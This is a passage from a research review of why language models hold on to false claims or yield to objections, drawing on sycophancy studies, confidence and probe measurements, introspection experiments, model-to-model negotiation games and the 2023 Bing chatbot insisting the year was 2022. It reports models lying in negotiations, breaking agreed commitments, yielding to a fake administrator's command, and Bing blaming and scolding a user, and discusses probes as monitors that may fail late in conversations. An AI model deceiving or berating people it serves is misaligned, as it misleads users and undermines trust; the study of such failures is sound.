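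In Tan's experiment, arguments and evidence made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more likely to accept both valid and false corrections. Compared with repeating the answer, appeals to evidence increased acceptance of valid corrections by 7.7 points and of false ones by 8.7. The smaller open models gained nothing from the evidence. These appeals cited facts and statistics that the models couldn't check, so the result doesn't show how a model treats a document it can compare with one in its own instructions, such as the chair seller's stock list.

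Later objections seem to add less than the first. Tan and colleagues found that the first message had the largest effect, and Jiang's models gained little after the fourth attempt. If the seller still offers 60 chairs after three corrections, a fourth in the same words will probably not help.

None of these experiments gave the objector a stake in the outcome. A negotiator that considered its partner's motives might distrust the buyer's number, even though the tested models accepted the objections.

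### Room to think, and whether sycophancy is the opposite of stubbornness

Lee's experiment suggests that making a model less sycophantic can make it more stubborn, depending on whether the model has room to reason, so the two traits may not be opposite ends of one scale. He asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection carried no information about whether the answer was correct, so a model could improve its answers only by reconsidering them.

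When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens per response, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones, for a discrimination score of about 4 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%, for a score of about 30. The empty objection lowered its accuracy slightly in the short replies and raised it by 5.7 points in the long ones. Many tests of sycophancy allow only a brief answer or a single letter, so they may underestimate how well models judge objections.

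Lee also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which wrong answers they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would give up. This worked for short replies, which suggests that both came from a single tendency to change the answer. For full replies, the classifier added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted. In another test, with no room for reasoning, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers. It then never gave up a right answer, but it also corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%.

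Without reasoning, then, a model that holds on to right answers more firmly also holds on to wrong ones. Tan and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model only to resist persuasion, though training it on good corrections as well preserved most of its openness. But a model that works through the question again can get better at both keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones. This favours a seller that counts the stock again before replying over one that has only learned to be firm or agreeable.

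A model's polite concession is a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. OLMo-2, another model Lee tested, opened about 80% of its full replies by conceding the point, but on the same questions it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

### Newer models

Tan and colleagues found that in three families of open models, the newer version gave up more right answers to safety questions than the older one, which they saw as a possible trend towards sycophancy. But Qwen2.5, which gave up right answers 31 points more often than Qwen2, also accepted valid corrections 33 points more often. Mistral's newer version did both about 20 points more often. These models had become more willing to change their answers, but not much better or worse at judging whether a challenge was valid. Only Llama clearly got worse at this, with its discrimination score falling from about 10 to −23.

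More recent commercial models show no steady trend toward yielding or holding firm. Huang and Zhang found that when a user asserted the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 yielded by 25.5 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9. When a user mildly disputed the verdict, Sonnet 5 yielded by 4.0 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 15.2. Claude Opus 5 did not move under either kind of pressure, even on stories where its own verdicts varied. These were moral judgements with no agreed right answer, so holding firm was not necessarily correct. In the study by Mao and colleagues, Opus 5 sometimes damaged sound work after a false accusation, so it does not hold firm on every kind of task.

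On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang again found large differences between current models. One recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Adding a written calculation to the model's earlier turn could make it keep its answer, whether right or wrong. A seller that says it has 60 chairs, 40 in the shop and 20 in a storeroom, may therefore be harder to correct than one that only says it has 60, even if the storeroom does not exist.

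## Measurements of confidence: fixation compared with ordinary confident error

Sondej blamed CICERO's stubbornness on unjustified confidence. If he was right, a stubborn derailment is an ordinary confident error that lasts longer, and a negotiator's confidence in its first claim should predict whether it will drop the claim. Jiang's experiments give one reason to doubt this, since a model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether feedback would improve that answer. Whether confidence predicts stubbornness also depends on what counts as confidence, because the usual measures often disagree.

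### Three ways to measure confidence

*Token probability* is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote, averaged over the tokens:

confidence = exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If the chair seller writes "60 chairs" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is. The seller could assign a high probability to a count of 60 but split it between "60 chairs" and "sixty chairs". A second "60" later in the negotiation may also get a high probability merely because the first is in the context.

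Another measure is *agreement across samples*. The model answers the same question several times, and its confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and getting three different wrong dates in three attempts. Any one of these answers would have looked like knowledge, but their disagreement shows that the model was guessing. The measure fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

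Researchers can also ask a model for its *stated confidence*, usually as a percentage. In a variant called P(True), they show the model its answer and compare the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". Stated percentages need no access to the model's workings, but models tend to give high ones whether their answers are right or wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), models gave their correct solutions to mathematical problems an average rating of 4.87 out of 5 and their wrong ones 4.55.

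Researchers often compare such measures by AUROC, the chance that a measure gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues found that agreement across five samples scored 0.82, P(True) 0.72, and token probability and stated confidence both about 0.67. None of these measures is accurate enough for a buyer to rely on a confident answer.

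### Wrong answers held with high confidence

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) called a wrong answer a *delusion* if the model was more confident in it than it was, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions. They tested openly available Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the factual question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table shows what share of each model's errors on TriviaQA counted as delusions under each measure of confidence.

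| Model | Wrong answers | Token probability | Agreement | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |

The larger models made fewer errors, but delusions did not consistently make up a smaller share of those errors. The results differ so much between confidence measures that "high confidence" is hardly a single property. For Qwen2.5-72B, three times as many of the same wrong answers count as delusions under P(True) as under token probability.

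The threshold may account for some of the high figures. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in nine answers out of ten and 50% in the tenth, regardless of whether it is right. Its average confidence in correct answers is 95%, so the 90% of its errors stated with 100% confidence exceed the threshold and count as delusions, even though the model is no more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Mistral's 91.8% could have arisen in a similar way.

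Still, models insisted on their delusions more often than on their other wrong answers. This was in the test closest to a challenge, where the researchers showed a model its own answer and asked it to look for problems, correct any it found, and reply "I insist" only if it found none.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, gave a similar result. The researchers trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong. When half of the training examples were such refusals, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 91.3% of the test questions on which it had made other errors, but only 72.7% of those that had produced delusions. It also became too cautious, declining 56.9% of all questions though it had originally got only 28.8% wrong.

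Documents reduced both kinds of error by similar amounts. When three of the models could read 20 relevant passages before answering, delusions fell by 65% to 72% and other wrong answers by 55% to 69%. This suggests that a stock list might help a model acting as a seller avoid false claims, but it doesn't show whether documents help once a model has already given a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues used a method they call debate, in which models voted on an answer but didn't try to change each other's minds. Three other models answered each question, and the researchers discarded the tested model's answer unless enough of them agreed with it. When GPT-3.5's answers needed only one supporting vote, this filter removed 72.3% of its ordinary errors but only 29.6% of its delusions, which suggests that models share many of their most confident mistakes.

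All of these tests used isolated questions, and nobody disputed an answer and gave a reason. The study therefore shows that confident errors resist revision, but it does not show fixation in a dialogue. Because it selects errors by their confidence, it would also miss a derailment that began with a tentative claim.

*HACK* (2025) describes errors that a model makes with high certainty even though other tests show that it has the correct answer. The chair seller may be making a similar error, since it offers the wrong number while the list is in its context.

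### Why training rewards a confident guess

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two stages. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, but some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once in the text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

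Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who optimise for these tests reward guessing.

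The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability *p* then expects

score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points, and the model that is 60% sure expects to lose 3 points by guessing.

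This can explain why a seller without a stock list writes "we have 60 chairs" when it should write "I'd have to check". It doesn't explain why the seller repeats the number after the buyer pastes the list, which shows 40. By then 40 is the best guess, and a model trained to score well on tests should give it. A test that asks each question once doesn't score what a model does after a correction, so training for such tests may leave that behaviour to chance. But the theory doesn't explain why the model would keep repeating the false number.

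### Signs of error inside the model

For each token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. If a probe can detect an error while the model asserts it, the model contains information that doesn't appear in its output.

Yuan and colleagues found such information in mathematical solutions. Their probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.82 for the best of the other measures. In a smaller test, activations from the first step of a solution alone gave a score of 0.79, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe rated an error as likely.

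The researchers call this hidden awareness, which goes further than the evidence. A probe learns from solutions that people have already marked as right or wrong, and it can find a pattern that the model itself never uses. The researchers' attempts to exploit the signal are consistent with that possibility. Shifting the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Even when the researchers asked for a second attempt only after solutions they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

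The signal may also be easier to detect from a model's output than it seems. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined the signals available from the output, then found that adding the model's activations raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06, depending on the model and task.

Other experiments found a signal that models do use. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed.

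Gemma mostly failed to detect its errors, since it almost always revised an answer once it had flagged it as wrong. Its activations just after the answer, before the request to check appeared, predicted which errors it would flag with an AUROC of 0.96. Token probability did no better than chance, at 0.48. When the researchers corrupted the model's record of its answer, restoring the activations at this point also restored error detection, so the signal plays a causal part. For most of the errors that Gemma judged correct, the signal already predicted that verdict, so "oblivious" seems a fair description.

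Some errors may be hard to detect from a model's activations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished errors by how strongly they depended on what the model had learned about the subject. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association, since he is often mentioned with the city. In Llama-3-8B, such errors produced activations much like those of correct recall, and probes trained to tell the two apart scored only 0.58 to 0.69. For errors without a strong association, probes scored 0.91 to 0.93. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true.

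This makes it hard to guess what a probe would find in the chair seller. If the seller invented the 60, a probe might detect that. But by the third message, the seller can copy the number from its own earlier messages, and nobody has tested whether a probe's reading would then look more like invention or recall.

### When the signal changes during a conversation

Most probes are trained on single answers and may become unreliable later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate true from false answers to general questions. They then replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B and tested the probe after each turn. In one conversation, the assistant talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe kept working for basic science, but on questions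 related to the conversation it began to rate false answers as more factual than true ones.

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's reading swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. A story on a similar theme, clearly presented as science fiction, moved the reading much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing anything like a belief.

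A seller that has argued for 60 chairs over several messages is also playing a role. A probe might mark "60 chairs" as factual, either because the model's internal state no longer contains a usable signal of the error or because the probe no longer measures truth in that context. The replayed conversations were few and mostly extreme, so a dispute over a stock count may not have the same effect. Anyone who monitors a negotiator with a probe would still need to test the probe on disputed claims late in a conversation.

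### Disowning words and disowning claims

Another test of "oblivious" is whether a model can detect a problem in its own earlier message. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

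To test how models recognize planted words, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the sentence before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to deny having chosen the word, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern after the planted word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare a planted word with what it had been about to say.

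A check like this catches output that differs from what the model was about to write, but not a false claim that matches it. If the chair seller was about to write "60" and wrote it, its words match its earlier state, so the check would give it no reason to object. The invented reason for "bread" also suggests that a stubborn negotiator might invent reasons when asked to explain itself. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 detected and named an added concept only about 20% of the time.

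In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model recognises planted text and whether the model departs from that text. They inserted statements that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as for blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged untampered text.

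In 32% to 40% of trials, the model either recognised the planted text or departed from it, but not both. When the planted text was a complete earlier reply, as in a negotiation, Opus returned to its own preference without flagging the text in 28% of trials, and flagged the text but went along with it in 4%. When the planted text was the start of the current reply, Opus flagged it but went along with it in 28% of trials.

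A model may make some checks only when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They could reverse the verdict by altering the model's stored record of the question after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its report. The model evidently compared the answer with the question at that point, so a negotiator that isn't asked may never make the comparison.

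In other cases, a signal exists but does not reach the output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's output denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the end of its processing. When the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

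These experiments leave both readings of "oblivious" open, since some models had no usable sign of an error and others had one but did not act on it. A seller with the stock list in its context is at least as likely to have a sign and fail to act on it as to have none, because finding the error only requires comparing two numbers already in that context.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tracked a negotiator's confidence in a false claim, turn by turn, while the other party challenges it. The nearest study is *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). Debating models stated their chance of winning in each round, and the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3% despite the opposing arguments. The two sides cannot both have an 83% chance of winning. But a debater can state a high chance of winning with a claim it rates as false, so these figures don't measure confidence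 in the claim.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) measures confidence in an answer at every turn, but in its tasks each turn adds helpful information, and nobody disputes a false claim.

The chair sale could provide the missing case. Researchers would give a seller the stock list, run the sale many times and keep the runs in which the seller wrongly offers 60 chairs. If that happened once in 50 sales, 10,000 runs would yield about 200 natural errors. Planting the error would take fewer runs, but the seller might treat a planted "60" differently from its own. In each kept run, the buyer would first object without evidence, then name the right number, and finally paste the list.

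After every message, the researchers would copy the conversation and question the copy, so that measuring the seller's confidence did not affect the sale. They would ask how many chairs there are, record the probabilities of 40 and 60, and sample the answer 20 times. They would also ask the seller to state its confidence as a percentage, and take a reading from a probe tested on late turns of similar disputes. The most informative runs would be those in which the seller still offers 60 after seeing the list.

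| Confidence in 60 after the list | Likely explanation if the seller still offers 60 |
|---|---|
| Stays about as high as before | The correction did not register, or the seller rejected it |
| Falls sharply | The correction registered, but the seller did not act on it |
| Falls, then climbs with each new offer | The seller's own messages are restoring the claim |

To test whether persistence is just high confidence, the researchers would compare sellers that were equally sure of 60 at the start. If only chance separated those that derailed from those that recovered, initial confidence would explain as much as any measure could. If sellers with low initial confidence derailed as often as more confident sellers, Sondej's explanation would be wrong for this task.

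As with the discrimination score, the experiment would need invalid challenges, such as a buyer insisting on 30 chairs after the seller has correctly offered 40.

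## Experiments with models that negotiate or plan together

Researchers have had models bargain and plan with a partner and recorded where the conversations went wrong. These experiments are closer to the chair sale than quizzes are, because the partner has its own information and often its own interests. But in most of them the partner is another model, so they are weaker evidence of how a negotiator responds to a person.

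### A bargaining game with a known best outcome

Yao and colleagues built a game in which they could calculate the best joint result and compare it with what the players achieved. Two models share a supply of, for example, 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget and three private projects, such as one that uses 2 stone and earns 6 points. In every round the models exchange up to five messages each, then choose their purchases independently. If they ask for more of any resource than the supply holds, the game cancels the round and neither scores.

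Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in all six pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. Each pairing played 120 games of four rounds, for 720 games and 2,880 rounds in total. In the easiest games, both models could carry out their best plans at once. In the hardest, they could together earn at most about half the sum of their individual best results. In half of the games, the partners stayed the same throughout. In the other half, the researchers wiped one model's context after each round, so it had no record of having played with its partner before.

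The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had full information, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain the poor results. In the hardest games, pairs that could talk earned 63.2% of the best joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not. The pairs that could talk still found the best joint plan in only a third of those rounds.

### Repeating a poor plan

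Yao and colleagues measured anchoring by counting how often a pair repeated its exact purchases from the previous round in games where the projects stayed the same. The figures for improvable rounds come from 339 valid rounds that fell short of the best joint result.

| Previous round | Games | Pairs that repeated their purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | All | 0.6% |
| Valid but improvable | All | 29.2% |
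| Valid but improvable | Same partner throughout | 40.7% |
| Valid but improvable | One model's context wiped each round | 15.9% |

The same models were therefore rigid after a mediocre result but flexible after a plain failure, probably because the feedback differed. After an annulled round, the feedback states that total demand exceeded supply and that the model earned nothing. After a mediocre round, it lists the model's reward and its partner's purchases but does not indicate that a better plan exists.

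Repeating a mediocre plan is anchoring rather than derailment, because the plan was feasible and the models may have had no reason to drop it. A seller that offers 60 chairs when it has 40 more closely resembles a pair that asks for 12 wood when only 10 are available, and such pairs almost never repeated their purchases. This suggests that models can abandon an impossible plan once they have clear proof that it failed.

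That proof came from the game, though, which was neutral, and only after the deal had collapsed. A buyer wants to persuade the seller to give way before then, with her word or her stock list. The 0.6% also counts only cases in which both models repeated their purchases. If one model demanded 8 stone again and the other gave up its share, the pair's purchases changed, so the case was not counted even though the first model had repeated its demand.

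The lower rate after a context wipe fits the idea that a model's earlier messages keep it following a plan, which suggests that starting a fresh context might help. A simpler possible explanation is that the model has forgotten the old plan and can repeat it only by coming up with it again.

In a further 120 games, the researchers told Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects from the start. The pair reasoned from incompatible beliefs about the situation in only 1.0% of rounds, down from 37.5%, but repeated 46.7% of improvable plans, up from 23.1%. This suggests that clinging to a false belief and clinging to a poor plan are different faults. Yao and colleagues think the better-informed models agreed on a plan early and then saw no need to renegotiate. They tested only one pairing, but the result suggests that giving a buyer and seller the same stock list could end their disagreement about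 how much stock there is and still leave them with a poor deal.

### Two rule sheets and a broken promise

In one exchange from these games, both models seem to show stubborn derailment. One wrote that, according to its rules, project C required 2 stone. The other replied that its own project C needed 5 gold, not stone. Neither gave way, and the model that annotated the transcripts noted that each had treated its own information as authoritative.

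Both players were probably right. The game gives every player projects with the same three names but different requirements, and the instructions mention that the other party has its own projects. The mistake was assuming there was only one project C. In another game, a model noticed the same kind of mismatch and asked its partner which set of rules the partner was using, which is a better way to start clearing up the confusion.

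In a third game, one model dropped a false claim after a single correction. It had proposed a division based on a wrong idea of what its partner's project needed. The partner wrote that there might be some confusion, gave the right requirements and proposed a new division based on them. The first model accepted, both bought what they had agreed, and the round reached the best joint result. This was an easy case, because the partner obviously knew its own project best and the new division suited both models.

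The study doesn't show how often such corrections succeed. The annotating models labelled 21.4% of rounds as having unresolved misunderstandings and 23.8% as having successful recoveries, but the recovery figure is unreliable. In 40 rounds that people also labelled, the people marked recoveries in 15% and the model in 40%.

Models also did not reliably buy what they had agreed to buy. According to the annotations, a model broke a concrete commitment without warning in 41.7% of annulled rounds. In one case, a model proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood. Its partner agreed and bought the remaining 8 stone and 2 wood, but the proposer then bought 10 wood, so the round failed. The proposer's private reasoning included roughly how much stone the partner would take "as discussed", but not its own promise about the wood.

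Telling Qwen and GPT-5 mini about each other's projects hardly changed how often they broke commitments (14.8% of rounds before, 13.8% after). The buyer should therefore check the invoice even after the chair seller has written "40 chairs".

### Partners that fail to undo an error

A false claim can also persist because two models accept each other's statements too readily. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), pairs of models controlled a robot and a humanoid in a simulated house. Each model had only its own observations and the other's messages. One task began with moving an electric kettle from the kitchen to the entryway.

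The robot immediately and falsely reported that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid had just failed to find a kettle in the kitchen, but it confirmed that this part of the task was complete. The robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was. In a message labelled as a correction, the humanoid told the robot that the kettle had already been moved, and the robot agreed. Much later, the humanoid reported that it was placing the kettle on a dining-room chair. The pair completed no part of the task, whereas a pair that could not exchange messages completed 83.3% of it.

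Each model had reported the truth, then abandoned it because of what the other wrote. The false claim survived because the models accepted each other's messages too readily, so a model that yields easily can help sustain errors as well as correct them. A buyer's own model could also help sustain an error if it accepted the seller's count of 60 and passed it on.

The kettle episode is a chosen example, but invented or premature references were common. Depending on the condition, 60% to 69% of the objects the models mentioned were ones neither had yet observed. These figures include objects the models merely expected to find, so they don't measure hallucination alone. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, messages reduced the share of joint decisions in which both agents chose the same action from 94.1% to 1.5%, but the share of tasks they completed also fell, from 70.6% to 52.9%. All three models in the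 study were old by 2026, so the rates may not apply to current models.

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared how newer models and people recover from errors. Two partners saw the same room from different viewpoints and exchanged messages to answer a question about it. Human pairs answered 95.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning. People also used fewer words than the models, averaging about 200.

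In conversations where the partners had started on a wrong line of reasoning, human pairs recovered 79.3% of the time, pairs of Gemini 3 Pro 28.0%, and pairs of Qwen3-VL-32B 7.8%. In one failure, a Gemini model overlooked a second black desk in its view. Its partner reasoned correctly about some of the distances, but the two continued with the wrong desk and chose the wrong answer.

The gap is large, but part of it may reflect how often each group answered correctly. A third model judged whether a pair had recovered, and its instructions described an unrepaired error as one that led to a wrong answer. Pairs that were better at the task would therefore tend to score better on recovery too. The partners also had to discover most errors themselves, whereas the chair buyer states the error and supplies the proof, so the study is better evidence that models fail to notice errors than that they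 refuse to accept corrections.

### How firmly bargainers hold their offers

A negotiator's offers are easier to measure than its beliefs. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models at negotiating the sale of a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

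The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here *x* is the round and *y* the offer. The parameter *a* sets how abruptly the offers move, *b* how far they move, *c* when they move fastest, and *d* the level around which they move. From this, the researchers calculated a Concession-Rigidity Index:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

*T* is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which the offers change fastest. A negotiator with an index near 1 makes its concessions in a short burst, and one with an index near 0 spreads them over the whole negotiation.

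| Negotiator | Index as buyer | Index as seller | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

By this measure, human buyers were more rigid than every model buyer, while among sellers only GPT-4o-mini was more rigid than people. Human buyers concentrated their fastest concessions in about 2 of 5.6 rounds, while GPT-4.1-mini spread them over nearly all 5. People also settled in the middle of the possible range, so a high rigidity index does not indicate poor negotiating.

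The index also doesn't show how much a negotiator concedes, because it doesn't include *b*. A seller who drops the price by $10,000 in one message and one who drops it by $100 can have the same score. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues describe the index as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to concede or repeats an offer, which is a different quantity. Under both descriptions, the index measures offers rather than false claims, and it can't identify a derailment.

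The researchers also found behavior closer to stubbornness. When they changed the instructions so that one or both sides were desperate for a deal or had good alternatives, most models hardly adjusted their opening positions. Sellers under pressure to sell still opened high, and buyers often stayed near $225,000. The buyers may have been following instructions, since the prompts published with the paper named $225,000 as their target price. A negotiator can look stuck on a number because it was told to aim for it, and the other side usually cannot see those instructions.

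### Diplomacy with general-purpose models

CICERO needed special training and a separate planner to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary chat models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and write their own orders. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could finish a game.

The game software rejected 6% to 14% of the orders, depending on the model, even though the prompt listed every legal move. When a model submitted an illegal order, the software prompted it again and eventually made the piece hold its position. Like the chair seller, these models made errors with the correct information in their context. But an illegal order is a single error, and the rejection rate doesn't show whether a model would have defended the move to another player.

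In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested what makes a player change its mind about another. They set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a particular method. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which had little effect. A fake administrator's command to obey also worked.

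The same small model, Mistral Small, played all the other countries, and each combination of method and persuading model had only 20 trials. The experiment also measured changes in attitude, not corrections of fact. Still, Mistral Small resisted reasoned arguments and yielded to false claims, which gives a reason to doubt that a model that yields to another player has weighed the argument. The same model could have looked stubborn or gullible depending on which messages it received.

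Mistral Small's passivity also depended heavily on its instructions, and some of it was easy to change. With the original prompt, the model told its pieces to hold their positions in 58.9% of its orders. After the researchers wrote increasingly forceful prompts against holding, the figure fell to 24.1%.

The method behind the persuasion experiment could help answer Sondej's question. Duffy and colleagues can save a game at an important moment and replay a single turn 30 to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the text that full games would require. Researchers could save a game just after a model proposes an illegal move, have the other player cite the rule, and count how often the model proposes the move again. In half of the replays, the other player should instead object to a legal move.

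### When the other party is a person

Only the oldest of these experiments describes a model ignoring something people repeatedly told it. In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) had 13 people work with GPT-3 in 77 conversations to assign reviewers to papers, plan a day in a city or arrange flights for two travellers. The people and the model shared a goal, so the people had no reason to mislead it.

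The model invented flights that weren't in its data. It ignored statements such as "I cannot make any flights on Friday", even when people sent them repeatedly. It sometimes agreed to one plan and then proposed another. In early trials it often got stuck making similar proposals. The researchers then told participants to accept the best proposal they could get. They note that the conversations could otherwise have been much longer.

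This is the closest match in these experiments to the chair sale, but it is weak evidence. The statement about Friday corrects a plan that ignored a traveller's needs, and that plan may not have contained a false claim. The researchers say the invented flights were a major source of frustration, but not whether anyone challenged a particular flight and saw the model offer it again. They don't report how often the model ignored corrections, and the instruction to settle cut short the conversations most likely to show persistence. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the trials are mainly of historical interest.

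Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, later had business students bargain with a much stronger model, GPT-5, at the end of a negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus, the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

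In negotiation games between models, Zhu and colleagues recorded lie rates of 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.3% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, where a negotiator can claim rival offers or urgent costs that nobody can check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% when there were several issues to 50.4% when there was only price. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share, so training a model on the price it obtains might not discourage false claims.

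Miscalculation, another source of false claims, has declined sharply in newer models. GPT-4.1's calculations were accurate only 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5 and 100% for GPT-5.2. A seller run by a current model should therefore rarely miscalculate the price of 40 chairs.

Zhu and colleagues scored the models on honesty, accuracy, reputation, how often they closed a deal, and whether they followed instructions and avoided deals worse than walking away. None of these scores measures what a model does after a student disputes a false statement. But the researchers have 144 completed negotiations between students and GPT-5, and they know what the model's private instructions contained, so they could search the transcripts for false statements that a student challenged with good reason and check whether GPT-5 relied on them again.

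## Observations of deployed assistants and agents

Companies, reporters and users have published a few conversations in which a deployed model made a false claim, someone objected, and the model argued back. Unlike most of the errors in the experiments, these arose naturally, and the people who encountered them had practical reasons to want them fixed. But people tend to publish their strangest conversations, as Sondej did with CICERO's, so these records can show that this happens but not how often.

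### Arguments about the year

In February 2023, Microsoft let users on a waiting list try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. One user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes the exchange from screenshots. Bing answered that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It then gave the current date correctly but claimed that it came before the release date: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

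Next, Bing abandoned the correct date, wrote that it was "very confident" the year was 2022, and apologized for the confusion. The user replied that their phone showed 2023. Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or that the user had accidentally changed its date. It then told the user they were wasting its time and recommended that they apologize, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The exchange ended without Bing correcting the error.

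This is a clear case of stubborn derailment. A phone can show the wrong date, but Bing had just written the same date itself. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* reports that Bing also gave the correct date when asked directly, so it had the information. Its first mistake was to put two dates in the wrong order, and its answer about the film would have been right if the year had been 2022. Bing may have invented a fact to justify that answer, as ChatGPT did in the snowballing experiments. The screenshots can't confirm this because they don't show the instructions and search results in Bing's context.

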